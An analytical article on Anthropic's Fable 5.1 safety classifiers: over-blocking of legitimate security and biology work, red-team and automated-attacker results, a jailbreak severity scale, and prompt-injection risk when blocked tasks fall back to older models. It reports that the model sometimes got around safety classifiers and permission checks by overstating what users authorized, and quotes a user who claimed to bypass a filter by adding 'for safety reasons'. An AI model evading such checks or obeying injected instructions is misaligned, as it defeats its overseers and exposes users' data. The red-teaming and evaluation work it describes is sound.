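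Users may see a different rate, however. In a footnote that paddo quotes, Anthropic blames the lost points on "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". If "earlier" means that Anthropic ran the test before it had finished updating the classifiers, the released model should lose fewer than the 5.1 points that paddo attributes to its safeguards.

The choice of tasks pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. This version of Terminal-Bench drops eight tasks, two of them because of refusals. That is sensible for comparing what models can do, but it removes some of the tasks on which safeguards cause the most trouble.

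Chance also makes the exact size of the gap uncertain. The standard error is about two points for each model, and paddo concludes that the gap is real. If the errors were independent, the 5.1-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, making it suggestive rather than conclusive. But both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable, and Anthropic confirms that the safeguards did intervene.

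The table can't show how much the safeguards improved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 13.8 points higher, but it is also a better model. Separating the two effects would require a score for Mythos 5 on the same version of the test.

Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats interventions. On Terminal-Bench, Opus took over when the safeguards intervened and could still solve the task. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and AutomationBench, which Anthropic groups with its tests of professional work, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Suppose the safeguards stop 5% of tasks, and that Fable 5.1 would have solved 60% of these and Opus 40%. The overall score drops by one point if Opus takes over, but by three if the stopped tasks score zero. The score with zeros is more relevant to a company whose software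 stops when a request is blocked, and the score with a fallback is more relevant to someone who uses Claude through Anthropic's own apps.

Independent testers had measured the problem in June. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests, and that most of the affected tasks were science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the answers from Opus and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

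Running the same tests on Fable 5.1 would be a straightforward way to check Anthropic's percentages. If the August update works as described, the 8% should have fallen a lot, since most of it came from science questions. Fable 5.1 also had fewer fallbacks than Fable 5 in Anthropic's attack tests, but the classifiers are supposed to intervene in those tests, so the results are a poor measure of false positives.

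### Why a refusal rate of 0% doesn't settle it

Anthropic switches off the classifiers to test how often the models themselves refuse requests. In this test, Fable 5.1 refused fewer harmless but sensitive requests than the other recent Claude models.

| Model | Programming interface | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

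This result doesn't show that over-blocking has almost disappeared. Fable 5 had a nearly perfect score of 0.01% on the same test even though its launch classifiers blocked almost all biology, so the test can't detect the problem that Fable 5's users complained about.

Sonnet 5 refused the most requests in this table, but its classifiers interrupted defensive coding less than Fable 5.1's did, so a programmer who relied on the table to avoid interruptions would choose the wrong model.

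### Users' experience after September 1

Users have provided much less public evidence about Fable 5.1 than about the launch of Fable 5. Paddo found two relevant comments on the forum Hacker News the day after the release. In one, a person who said they belonged to Anthropic's program for verified security professionals wrote that Fable was still unusable for detection engineering, which means writing the rules that alert a company to an attack. The other was about how the program grants access. Paddo called them "two anecdotes, not a survey", but added that nobody in the discussion had reported the opposite.

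The complaint fits what Anthropic has published. Detection rules have to describe attacks, so writing them involves a lot of commands and code that look suspicious. But the work is defensive, and Anthropic lists a closely related task, analyzing logs for signs of an attack, as benign. If the complaint is accurate, at least some of these blocks were probably errors of a kind that the September update was meant to reduce.

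Stronger evidence came in November with the next version. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If Anthropic is right and didn't permit any new uses, more than half of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked in those tests didn't need blocking.

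## Did protection against misuse weaken?

In cybersecurity, Anthropic's tests found no sign that Fable 5.1's safeguards let more harm through than Fable 5's. In biology, Anthropic loosened the classifier in August and has published no figures that would show whether protection weakened. The model without its classifiers has also become somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests, so preventing misuse now depends more on the classifiers.

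### Harmful requests from a fixed set

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges covering prohibited uses and the high-risk dual use it blocks for the general public. The classifiers flagged all of them (100% recall).

A perfect score proves more when the test has more examples. If a classifier catches 300 out of 300, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. With 3,000 out of 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%. A test that a classifier passes perfectly also can't show whether a later version is slightly better or worse.

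Recall also depends on what counts as harmful. Anthropic now lets anyone search source code for flaws, so when an attacker uses Fable 5.1 to do this, it doesn't count as a miss. The score shows that the classifiers enforce the current rule, but not whether that rule lets more harm through.

### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers try again when a request fails. To imitate them, Anthropic has a language model without safety training play a human tester who wants Fable 5.1 to carry out a cyberattack in an isolated environment. The attacker can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times per task. It is told when the safeguards have blocked a request, and it can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Software then checks whether the attack worked. The tasks include ransomware, large-scale data theft, exploiting known flaws and writing programs that copy themselves.

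The attacker succeeded in about 4.5% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, but it reran the test on both models, so the two figures are comparable.

These success rates are less precise than they look. If the test had 50 tasks and Anthropic ran each one eight times per model, a rate of 4.5% would mean 18 successes in 400 attempts. Chance alone could then produce a difference of about three percentage points between two models, in either direction. The result makes a large drop in protection unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed.

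The 4.5% figure also doesn't measure how often attackers succeed in practice. Outside the test, Anthropic could ban an account after dozens of suspicious requests, but a skilled human may find approaches that an automated attacker misses. Anthropic concludes that getting past the safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

Three outside organizations also attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards.

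| Tester | Size of the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files, each with a known flaw | Fable 5.1 found the flaws and sometimes demonstrated them, which the rules allow, but wrote no working exploit |
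| Gray Swan, questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful answers to 2 dual-use queries and to no harmful ones |

The Trajectory Labs test is the most informative about whether allowing more defensive work weakened protection against misuse. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks. In one, Fable 5.1 had only found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, it had given help that the policy allows, such as repairs and explanations. Six of those ten led to no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got a working exploit only by using a less capable model for the critical steps.

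Anthropic expects that less capable models would have done about as well without Fable 5.1. This is plausible, but Anthropic offers no comparison to support it. Testers could check by having those models do the same tasks alone. If Fable 5.1's contribution did matter, preventing it would require the classifiers to block ordinary repairs and explanations again.

All of this testing was brief compared with the attacks a released model has to withstand. Seventy-four hours is less than two working weeks for one person. The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension became known within three days of that model's launch.

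The testers may also have attacked the earlier, less precise version of the classifiers that was used for some of Fable 5.1's benchmark scores. If so, their results may not fully apply to the version that users received.

### What "no critical-severity jailbreak" rules out

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The term comes from a draft scale that Anthropic published in July, which rates jailbreaks on four criteria.

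| Criterion | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | it works for more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | turning it into a running attack takes less effort and less skill with language models |
| Discoverability | attackers can find or obtain it more easily |

The scores add up to one of five levels: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always level 0, however easy it is to use.

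Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would be at level 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The technique that led to Fable 5's suspension might also get a low rating, since Anthropic says weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

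The statement about Fable 5.1 rules out only jailbreaks at the top level, and only as far as Anthropic knows. Jailbreaks at level 3 could still exist. For example, a well-funded group might spend months developing a technique that makes Fable 5.1 write expert-level exploits for many targets. The technique would score zero for discoverability because it was hard to find, so it might not count as critical, even though the group could do great damage with it.

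Zvi Mowshowitz objects to how narrow this bar is, arguing that Anthropic would make the same statement whatever it had found, short of a fully critical jailbreak. Mowshowitz is also wary of the focus on universal jailbreaks and the added requirement that they be easy to discover, but thinks jailbreaks don't seem to be a problem for Fable 5.1 in practice, at least for now.

The objection is sound. The statement also can't show whether protection got better or worse, because Anthropic says the same about Fable 5 and Opus 5. The highest jailbreak level found for each model, and the number of jailbreaks at that level, would be much more informative.

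### The model without its classifiers

Anthropic also tests how the model itself responds to harmful requests when the classifiers are off. Some of these results got worse.

| Test without classifiers | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests, programming interface | 96.94% | 94.67% |
| The same on Claude.ai | 99.54% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate behavior throughout conversations about biological weapons, programming interface | 94% | 73% |
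| The same on Claude.ai | 92% | 89% |

For single requests sent through the API, the share of harmful responses rose from 3.06% to 5.33%. Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, whose share was 3.66%, and traces most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs, with smaller parts due to disordered eating and targeted violence. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the responses it marked as harmful discouraged drug use but still gave procedural detail.

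The cyber and biology classifiers aren't designed for these subjects, so they can't make up for most of this decline. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's standing instructions to the model almost eliminate the decline. Developers using the API have to write their own.

The drop in performance in conversations about biological weapons is more worrying. In this test, another Claude model plays a user who follows a script by Anthropic's policy experts and gradually steers the conversation toward something harmful. Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately at some point in 27% of these conversations, up from 6% for Fable 5. A conversation can fail for much less than explaining how to build a weapon, but Anthropic's reviewers found that in long conversations the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set.

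When the model refuses less often, the classifiers have to catch more to give the same protection. Suppose a user gets harmful help only if the model agrees to give it and the classifier misses it. If the model agrees in 6% of conversations and the classifier misses 5% of those, 0.3% of conversations end in harmful help. If the model agrees in 27%, the figure rises to 1.35%. To bring it back down to 0.3%, the classifier could miss only about 1.1% of the conversations in which the model agrees. In reality the two failures probably tend to occur together, because a conversation that misleads the model may also mislead the classifier.

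With the classifiers off, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, almost the same as the 90.7% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 would do more damage when it complied, because it is better at writing exploits.

While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found rare cases in which the model itself got around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. But a classifier that blocks harmless work gives a persistent model more occasions to look for a way around it.

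### How a fallback can expose the user

When a classifier blocks a request, an older model often takes over. This limits what a malicious user can do, but it can put an innocent user at risk of prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI will process, such as an email or a web page, and the AI follows them as if they came from the user. For example, an assistant summarizing someone's inbox might forward private messages to a stranger.

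Newer models are often better at ignoring such instructions. If a false positive moves a task to Opus 4.8, a model that may be easier to fool then handles the same files and messages.

Anthropic's tests for Fable 5.1 included fallbacks, so the results show which model each attack succeeded against. The table gives results with the extra prompt-injection safeguards switched off. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages Anthropic reports.

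| Test | Share handled by a fallback model | Successful attacks on the fallback model | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark | 23% | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | About 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Operating a computer | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
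| Browsing the web | 16% | 21 of about 176 (12%) | 8 of about 924 (0.9%) |

In both coding tests, every successful attack was on the fallback model. In the browsing test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were on a fallback model, 20 of them on Opus 4.8. But on Gray Swan's benchmark, fallbacks made no difference.

The choice of attacks may explain much of this. Gray Swan's benchmark used 1,804 attacks selected because they had worked on many different models. The earlier coding attacker had trained against older Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7. Attacks tuned to Opus 4.7 will probably work better on its close successor, Opus 4.8, than on Fable 5.1. The classifiers also determined which requests fell back, so the two models didn't face identical attacks. The tests show that fallbacks can create a serious weakness, but the size of the gap depends heavily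 on the attacker.

Most users have more protection than the table shows. Probes that check incoming material for injected instructions cut the stronger coding attacker's overall success rate against Fable 5.1, including fallbacks, from 56.87% to 12.80%. In the browsing test, no attack succeeded once Anthropic turned on its full set of protections.

Reducing false positives can therefore make users safer. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, halving the fallback rate would cut the attacker's overall success rate from about 57% to about 28%, if each model remained as vulnerable as before. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the fallback rate fell from 60% for Fable 5 to 23% for Fable 5.1. Attacks also succeeded less often, but mostly because Fable 5.1 was more robust. Their success rate fell just as sharply when no fallback occurred.

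Mowshowitz wants users to be able to stop a task instead of passing it to Opus 4.8, or at least to pass it to Opus 5. Stopping is safer when nobody is supervising an agent that has access to private data. Switching to Opus 5 is less clearly an improvement. Only one of the successful browsing attacks was on Opus 5, but in Anthropic's tests the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against that model. Opus 5 would also give more help than Opus 4.8 to a user whose cyber request is malicious.

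Fallbacks have a smaller effect on how the system treats harmful requests. Anthropic ran an automated audit of about 720 investigations per model, in which an AI investigator looks for bad behavior in simulated situations. Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, which ran without cyber classifiers or fallbacks. Fable 5.1 scored lower because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic calls the drops in score minor and points out that the older models' answers are less useful to an attacker. But sending a suspicious request to a weaker model is not always safer than letting the stronger one refuse it.

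### The missing evidence on biology

The recall test and the outside attacks described above all concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic has published no recall figure for the loosened biology classifier, and the 85% drop in blocks that Constantin reported doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through.

A small loss of recall could let through many more dangerous requests. If the old classifier caught 99% of them and the new one caught 95%, five times as many would get through. Ordinary users wouldn't notice, and the total number of blocks would hardly change, because dangerous requests are rare.

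Anthropic kept its older classifiers for a narrow set of weapons questions, and researchers had tested that kind of classifier extensively against jailbreaks. Anthropic also judges, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The main gap is therefore in research that looks like ordinary science but could lead to a new weapon. The broad classifier was meant to cover such research, and the underlying model has become less reliable in conversations about biological weapons.

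Anthropic could fill this gap by running the June and August classifiers on the same dangerous requests, including some disguised as harmless research, and publishing the share that each one detected. It could do this without revealing the requests. It could also let outside biologists try to get past the new classifier, as Trajectory Labs did in cybersecurity.

A comparison is also missing in cybersecurity, because Anthropic's robustness results for Fable 5.1 include no figure for the technique that the July classifier was built to block. Such a figure would be harder to interpret now, since Anthropic may have since permitted some of what the technique unlocked.

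### Reports of real misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include Russian espionage against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and data theft by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse case involving either model was illicit distillation.

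This is encouraging, but it doesn't cover Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1. It is also limited evidence about Fable 5, because the public had access to that model for only about nine weeks of the nine months. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it chose these cases because they were notable or new. Anthropic credits Fable's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's usefulness for attacks, but attackers may also have stayed with cheaper models that already met their needs.

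Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 may well be true. But attackers in these cases used Opus models, among others, for serious crimes, so the danger isn't necessarily low even if Fable 5.1 doesn't add to it.

No public report of attackers misusing Fable 5.1 seems to have appeared by early December. The record is short, however. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the model's successor on November 9, ten weeks after Fable 5.1 was released, and investigations of sophisticated attacks can take months. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

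## What can people do whose legitimate work is still blocked?

Most users can switch to the newer Fable 5.2, rephrase the request, accept an older model's answer or report the error. Security professionals and biologists can also apply to one of two trusted access programs. Neither program lists Fable among its models, so people who pass the vetting move to Mythos, which has the same weights, rather than getting a less restricted Fable.

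### Switching to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2, released on November 9, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, as Pogorelec reported. It also costs $8 per million input tokens instead of $10.

The documented rules have changed little. In most Claude apps, Anthropic still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. It reports scores for Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2 on its tests of attacking software and designing proteins, which suggests that the public model still blocks much of this work. The drop in blocks therefore probably came mostly from classifiers that recognize harmless requests better, so penetration testers and virologists will probably see little change.

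Benchmark scores also suggest that the safeguards now interfere less. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were 5.1 points apart on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page attributes to the safeguards. But the two benchmarks have different tasks, and a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance, since the standard error was about four points per model when Anthropic ran the science test in September.

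### Settings, retries and error reports

When Claude switches models, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, explains how to turn off automatic switching. The "Switch models when a message is flagged" option is under Settings > Capabilities, or under Config > Model & Output in Claude Code. With the option off, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try Fable again or send the same message to a less capable model.

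This is close to how Zvi Mowshowitz asked for tasks to be stopped. But an agent left to work overnight may sit idle until morning.

Anthropic says editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. But if a file triggered the block, starting a new conversation without that file is more likely to work.

When a request from a developer's own software is blocked and no fallback is set up, the software receives a stop reason and the status code 200, which normally means success. Software that checks only the status code may therefore handle the block as an ordinary answer.

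Users can report a mistaken block through "Send feedback". Anthropic says it uses these reports to narrow the safeguards, but it doesn't promise to review the individual case or to unblock the user.

### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that are blocked before any output, but it does charge for such blocks in biology, distillation and language-model development, where false positive rates are lowest. It says the charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Someone looking for a jailbreak may send thousands of versions of the same request, and free blocks would make that search cheaper.

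The charge is a weak deterrent, however. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each cost $100, which a well-funded group can easily afford. A biologist who submits a 200,000-token data file pays about $2 per block if none of the file is cached. Even with a low false positive rate, many legitimate users may pay, because a virologist whom the classifier blocks as intended is still charged.

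If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the text produced so far. It also charges for any answer from Opus, at Opus's rates. Opus can't reuse Fable's stored, processed version of the conversation, so Anthropic gives a credit.

### A hospital doctor with test results

Since Anthropic's August update to the biology classifier, Fable 5.1 should normally answer a hospital doctor who asks what a patient's unusual blood results could mean.

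A doctor's question about a patient who may have a rare viral infection is closer to virology, so it is more likely to be blocked. On Claude.ai, Opus 5 would then answer instead, which should be good enough for most clinical questions. The doctor can also remove material the question doesn't need, such as an attached research paper on the virus.

The outcome may be worse if the hospital uses its own software built on Claude. Unless the hospital's developers have configured a fallback, the doctor gets no answer and the hospital still pays for the blocked request. The doctor has to rely on the developers to fix this.

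Anthropic designed its program for biologists around professional research and development, so the program is little help to someone who only wants to interpret test results.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Until October, Anthropic's program for security professionals had a single level of access and covered only some Opus and Sonnet models. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026), Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 and divided the program into three tiers. The announcement says the safeguards on the generally available models "block most cyber work".

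Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for applicants, now also lists Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. People who only review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts don't need to apply.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
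| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organizations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Every applicant must describe their security work, and organizations must also confirm that they have certain protections, such as multi-factor login. From December 15, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived access keys for software. These rules make it harder for an attacker to steal a vetted user's access.

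No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or physical damage. The program doesn't affect the biology safeguards either.

Approval applies to one account, not to a person or a whole company. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant under the old rules, Anthropic warned that someone who signs in through a personal workspace will still be blocked. Under the new rules, administrators of most business accounts must also switch on access for particular teams after approval, so a member who is still blocked can start by asking their administrator whether this has been done.

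### A penetration tester with a signed contract

Suppose a bank hires a five-person firm to break into its network, and a tester asks Fable to write an exploit. Fable's classifier blocks the request, as Anthropic intended. Opus 4.8 takes over, but its own cyber safeguards may block the request too. Showing Claude the contract won't help, because the classifier can't check whether it is genuine.

The firm has to apply for Red Team Access from a Claude Enterprise or developer account. It must confirm, among other things, that it runs background checks on its staff and controls the devices they use. A well-known firm can then prove what it does with a single credential, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. A smaller firm without one must meet all of these conditions:

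- It registered as a business at least a year ago.
- It has public information about its testing services.
- At least two of its testers hold certifications in offensive security.
- It can supply a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

The contract can therefore help after all, if it includes a statement of work that the firm can submit.

Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems. To work for the bank, the firm needs a second approval, for a managed service in which its staff operate Claude and the bank receives only finished reports. Anthropic aims to decide on managed-service approvals in about a week. Applying for the two approvals in sequence would take about three weeks if Anthropic met its targets, but Red Team reviews are running late because of high demand. That is too slow for a test that starts next Monday. In the meantime,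 the firm may get Defense Access, which doesn't include penetration testing.

The bank may also object to the program's data rules, because it won't want a third party to keep a record of how to break in. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and the exemption it describes applies only to internal work.

A freelance tester is worse off than the five-person firm. Individuals can get only Defense Access. A one-person business can't provide two certified testers, so it would need an accreditation, a CVE credit or a similar credential in its own name.

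### Claude Security

Companies that only want to find and fix flaws in their own source code can use Claude Security without joining the program. It scans their code and returns a list of flaws, each with a category, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every fix. Claude Security has used a Mythos model since August 21 and now runs on Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why the company lets people use Mythos through Claude Security without vetting each user. The greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, which lets a malicious user steer it. Claude Security's customers can't write their own instructions to Mythos, so they can't ask it to turn a flaw into an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the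 same way.

But Fable 5.1 can already search source code, so the product gives code owners a stronger search rather than permission to do something new. It doesn't replace a penetration test. When Anthropic announced the change, the product was available only to Claude Enterprise customers. Anthropic set up a separate fund of $35 million in Claude credits for open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers.

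### The Life Sciences Verification Program

This program gives biologists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards and leaves all other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and enrolled the first participants with the government's help. At the beginning of September, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, and IntuitionLabs described the program as invite-only.

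By November 9, researchers could apply to the program through an online form. Anthropic called it "recently expanded" and invited applications from organizations pursuing beneficial uses in biomedical research. On its product pages for the new models, Anthropic addresses life sciences researchers more generally but gives no admission criteria, processing times or participant numbers, so biologists can't judge their chances of admission as easily as penetration testers can.

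It is also unclear whether biologists outside the United States can join the program. In September, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to admit international partners as quickly as possible. Biologists who aren't in the program can still use Opus 5, which has only narrow biology safeguards.

### Who is left out

The cyber program has no general rule against foreign applicants. But the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers the laws where an organization operates and the risk that someone will divert the model's capabilities or force the organization to share its access. Anthropic could therefore turn down a capable security firm because of its government. The company is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every application for Specialized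 Access in collaboration with the US government.

Independent researchers with a paid plan can get Defense Access, which is enough for much of the work of finding and confirming flaws. Students have fewer options. Practicing attacks on a deliberately vulnerable computer is legal and common in security courses, but it is offensive work, which requires Red Team Access. Universities can apply for that only for a named team with professional evidence, so a class of beginners is unlikely to qualify.

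Neither program helps AI safety researchers whose work triggers the safeguard against language-model development. They can only use the general options, such as rephrasing the request or working with Opus.

There is little public evidence on how well the programs work for their members. The cyber program member who told Hacker News in September that Fable was still unusable for detection engineering was describing the old version of the program, which didn't cover Fable or Mythos. Defense Access now includes detection engineering on Mythos, so that person may fare better today. Another commenter, whom paddo also cites, reported that the program lifted safeguards for a whole organization rather than for individual users. Administrators of larger accounts can now choose which teams get access, but on the smaller Team plan everyone still gets it.

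Anthropic warns vetted members of every tier that classifiers may still block work their tier allows. In the September approval email, it gave members a form for reporting such errors and promised that its staff would review each reported block.

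## How should false alarms be weighed against missed misuse?

Every classifier that stops some misuse also stops some legitimate work, so Anthropic has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to block to catch one more harmful one. Decision theory has a simple rule for such choices. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, C the cost of blocking a harmless request, and H the cost of letting a harmful one through. Blocking then costs (1 − p) · C on average and answering costs p · H, so the company should block when

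p > C / (C + H)

If a mistaken block costs the user $1 worth of time and a missed attack does $999 of damage, the company should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack. That includes a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

H is an average over all harmful requests, most of which cause no damage. If one harmful request in 1,000 leads to $5 million of damage and the others to none, H is $5,000. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on C or H when it explains its safeguards, and any numbers would be rough. The rule is still useful because most disagreements about Fable's safeguards are about one of the rule's three quantities.

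### How fallback and catastrophe move the threshold

Suppose a blocked programmer who gets no answer loses $10 worth of time, while one who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses only $1. With H at $10,000, the threshold for blocking drops from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. A company that introduces fallback and follows the rule will block more often, because each block does less damage. This may partly explain why Fable's users saw so many interventions.

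Fallback to Opus 4.8 also lowers H, because a block withholds only what Fable can do beyond Opus 4.8. Fable is much better at writing exploits but only slightly better at finding flaws in source code, so the threshold for blocking should be higher for finding flaws.

When a missed request could lead to a catastrophe, the threshold approaches zero. If one harmful biology request in 100,000 led to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, H would be $10 million. With C at $1, the company should block any request with more than a 1 in 10 million chance of being misuse. If 10 requests in a million are malicious, the average request's chance of being misuse is 100 times that threshold, so the classifier has to block by default and allow only requests that look clearly safe.

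Taken to the limit, this reasoning would forbid any release. If H is infinite, the company should block every request with any chance of being harmful, which means all of them. Anyone who supports releasing the model must therefore accept a finite H. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that risks can never be reduced to precisely zero.

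The rule also treats p as fixed, but attackers copy whatever wording gets through, so p rises for that wording. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who claimed Fable would help with research on how AI models work internally as long as the user kept adding "for safety reasons" and never wrote "improve". Mowshowitz suspected such users were mostly joking or guessing, but pointed out that people with bad intentions can try the same thing.

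### What rarity does to the numbers

Suppose Fable receives a million requests, of which 10 are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The second column below shows the same classifier with 60% fewer false positives and the same recall.

| | Before | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | About 5,000 | About 2,000 |
| Malicious requests blocked, on average | 9.9 | 9.9 |
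| Share of blocks that are correct | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked for each malicious one | About 505 | About 202 |

The cut spares 3,000 people a mistaken block, but 99.5% of the remaining blocks are still mistakes. Even when a classifier is very good, users who say that nearly every block they see is wrong may be right.

The classifier can still be worth running. Before the cut, it is better than no classifier if a missed attack does more than about 505 times as much harm as a mistaken block. After the cut, the threshold is about 202 times. For serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, many people would put the ratio far higher.

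But an average like this can hide a wasteful safety margin. Suppose the company lowers the threshold until recall rises from 99% to 99.9%, and false positives double from 5,000 to 10,000 per million requests. The classifier then catches only 0.09 more malicious requests per million, so it blocks more than 55,000 additional harmless requests for each additional malicious one. The classifier as a whole may be worth having even if the last part of its margin is not. Judging that margin requires knowing how much misuse it catches that a narrower one would miss, and Anthropic has published no such figure.

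### Three ways to make fewer mistakes

When a company raises the threshold for blocking, its classifier blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more malicious ones. For example, if 1,000 of 100 million requests are malicious, a classifier with the same starting rates as before blocks 500,000 harmless requests and misses 10 malicious ones. If a higher threshold reduces the mistaken blocks to 200,000 but raises the misses to 50, users get 300,000 more answers and 40 more malicious requests get through. That is an improvement only if a miss does less than 7,500 times as much harm as a mistaken block.

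A better classifier might also make only 200,000 mistaken blocks while still missing only 10 malicious requests. This wouldn't require anyone to accept more risk, but researchers would need time to build it.

Even a perfect classifier can't tell a penetration tester from an attacker if both send the same text. Suppose that 1 in 20 exploit requests from the general public is malicious, but only 1 in 5,000 from verified testers. If the company blocks requests whose probability of being malicious is above 1 in 1,000, it should block the public's requests and answer the testers'. For work like this, knowing who is asking can help more than any improvement to the classifier. But verification adds paperwork and delay, and it excludes people who can't prove what they do. Thieves will also try to steal verified accounts.

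### Start broad and narrow later

Anthropic launched with broad classifiers because misuse in biology could be catastrophic and more precise ones would have taken longer. Missed misuse is also harder to undo than a false alarm, since nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once Fable has given them, while a student whose question it blocks in June can ask again in August.

Anthropic also says the US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment describes several states as likely to have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The company fears that access to an unrestricted model could speed up such programs.

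This is good evidence that dangerous actors exist, but weaker evidence that a broad classifier stops them. A state program has its own scientists and can spend months looking for a jailbreak. A broad classifier is probably more effective against a small group with some training and little time, although such a group is less able to use what it learns.

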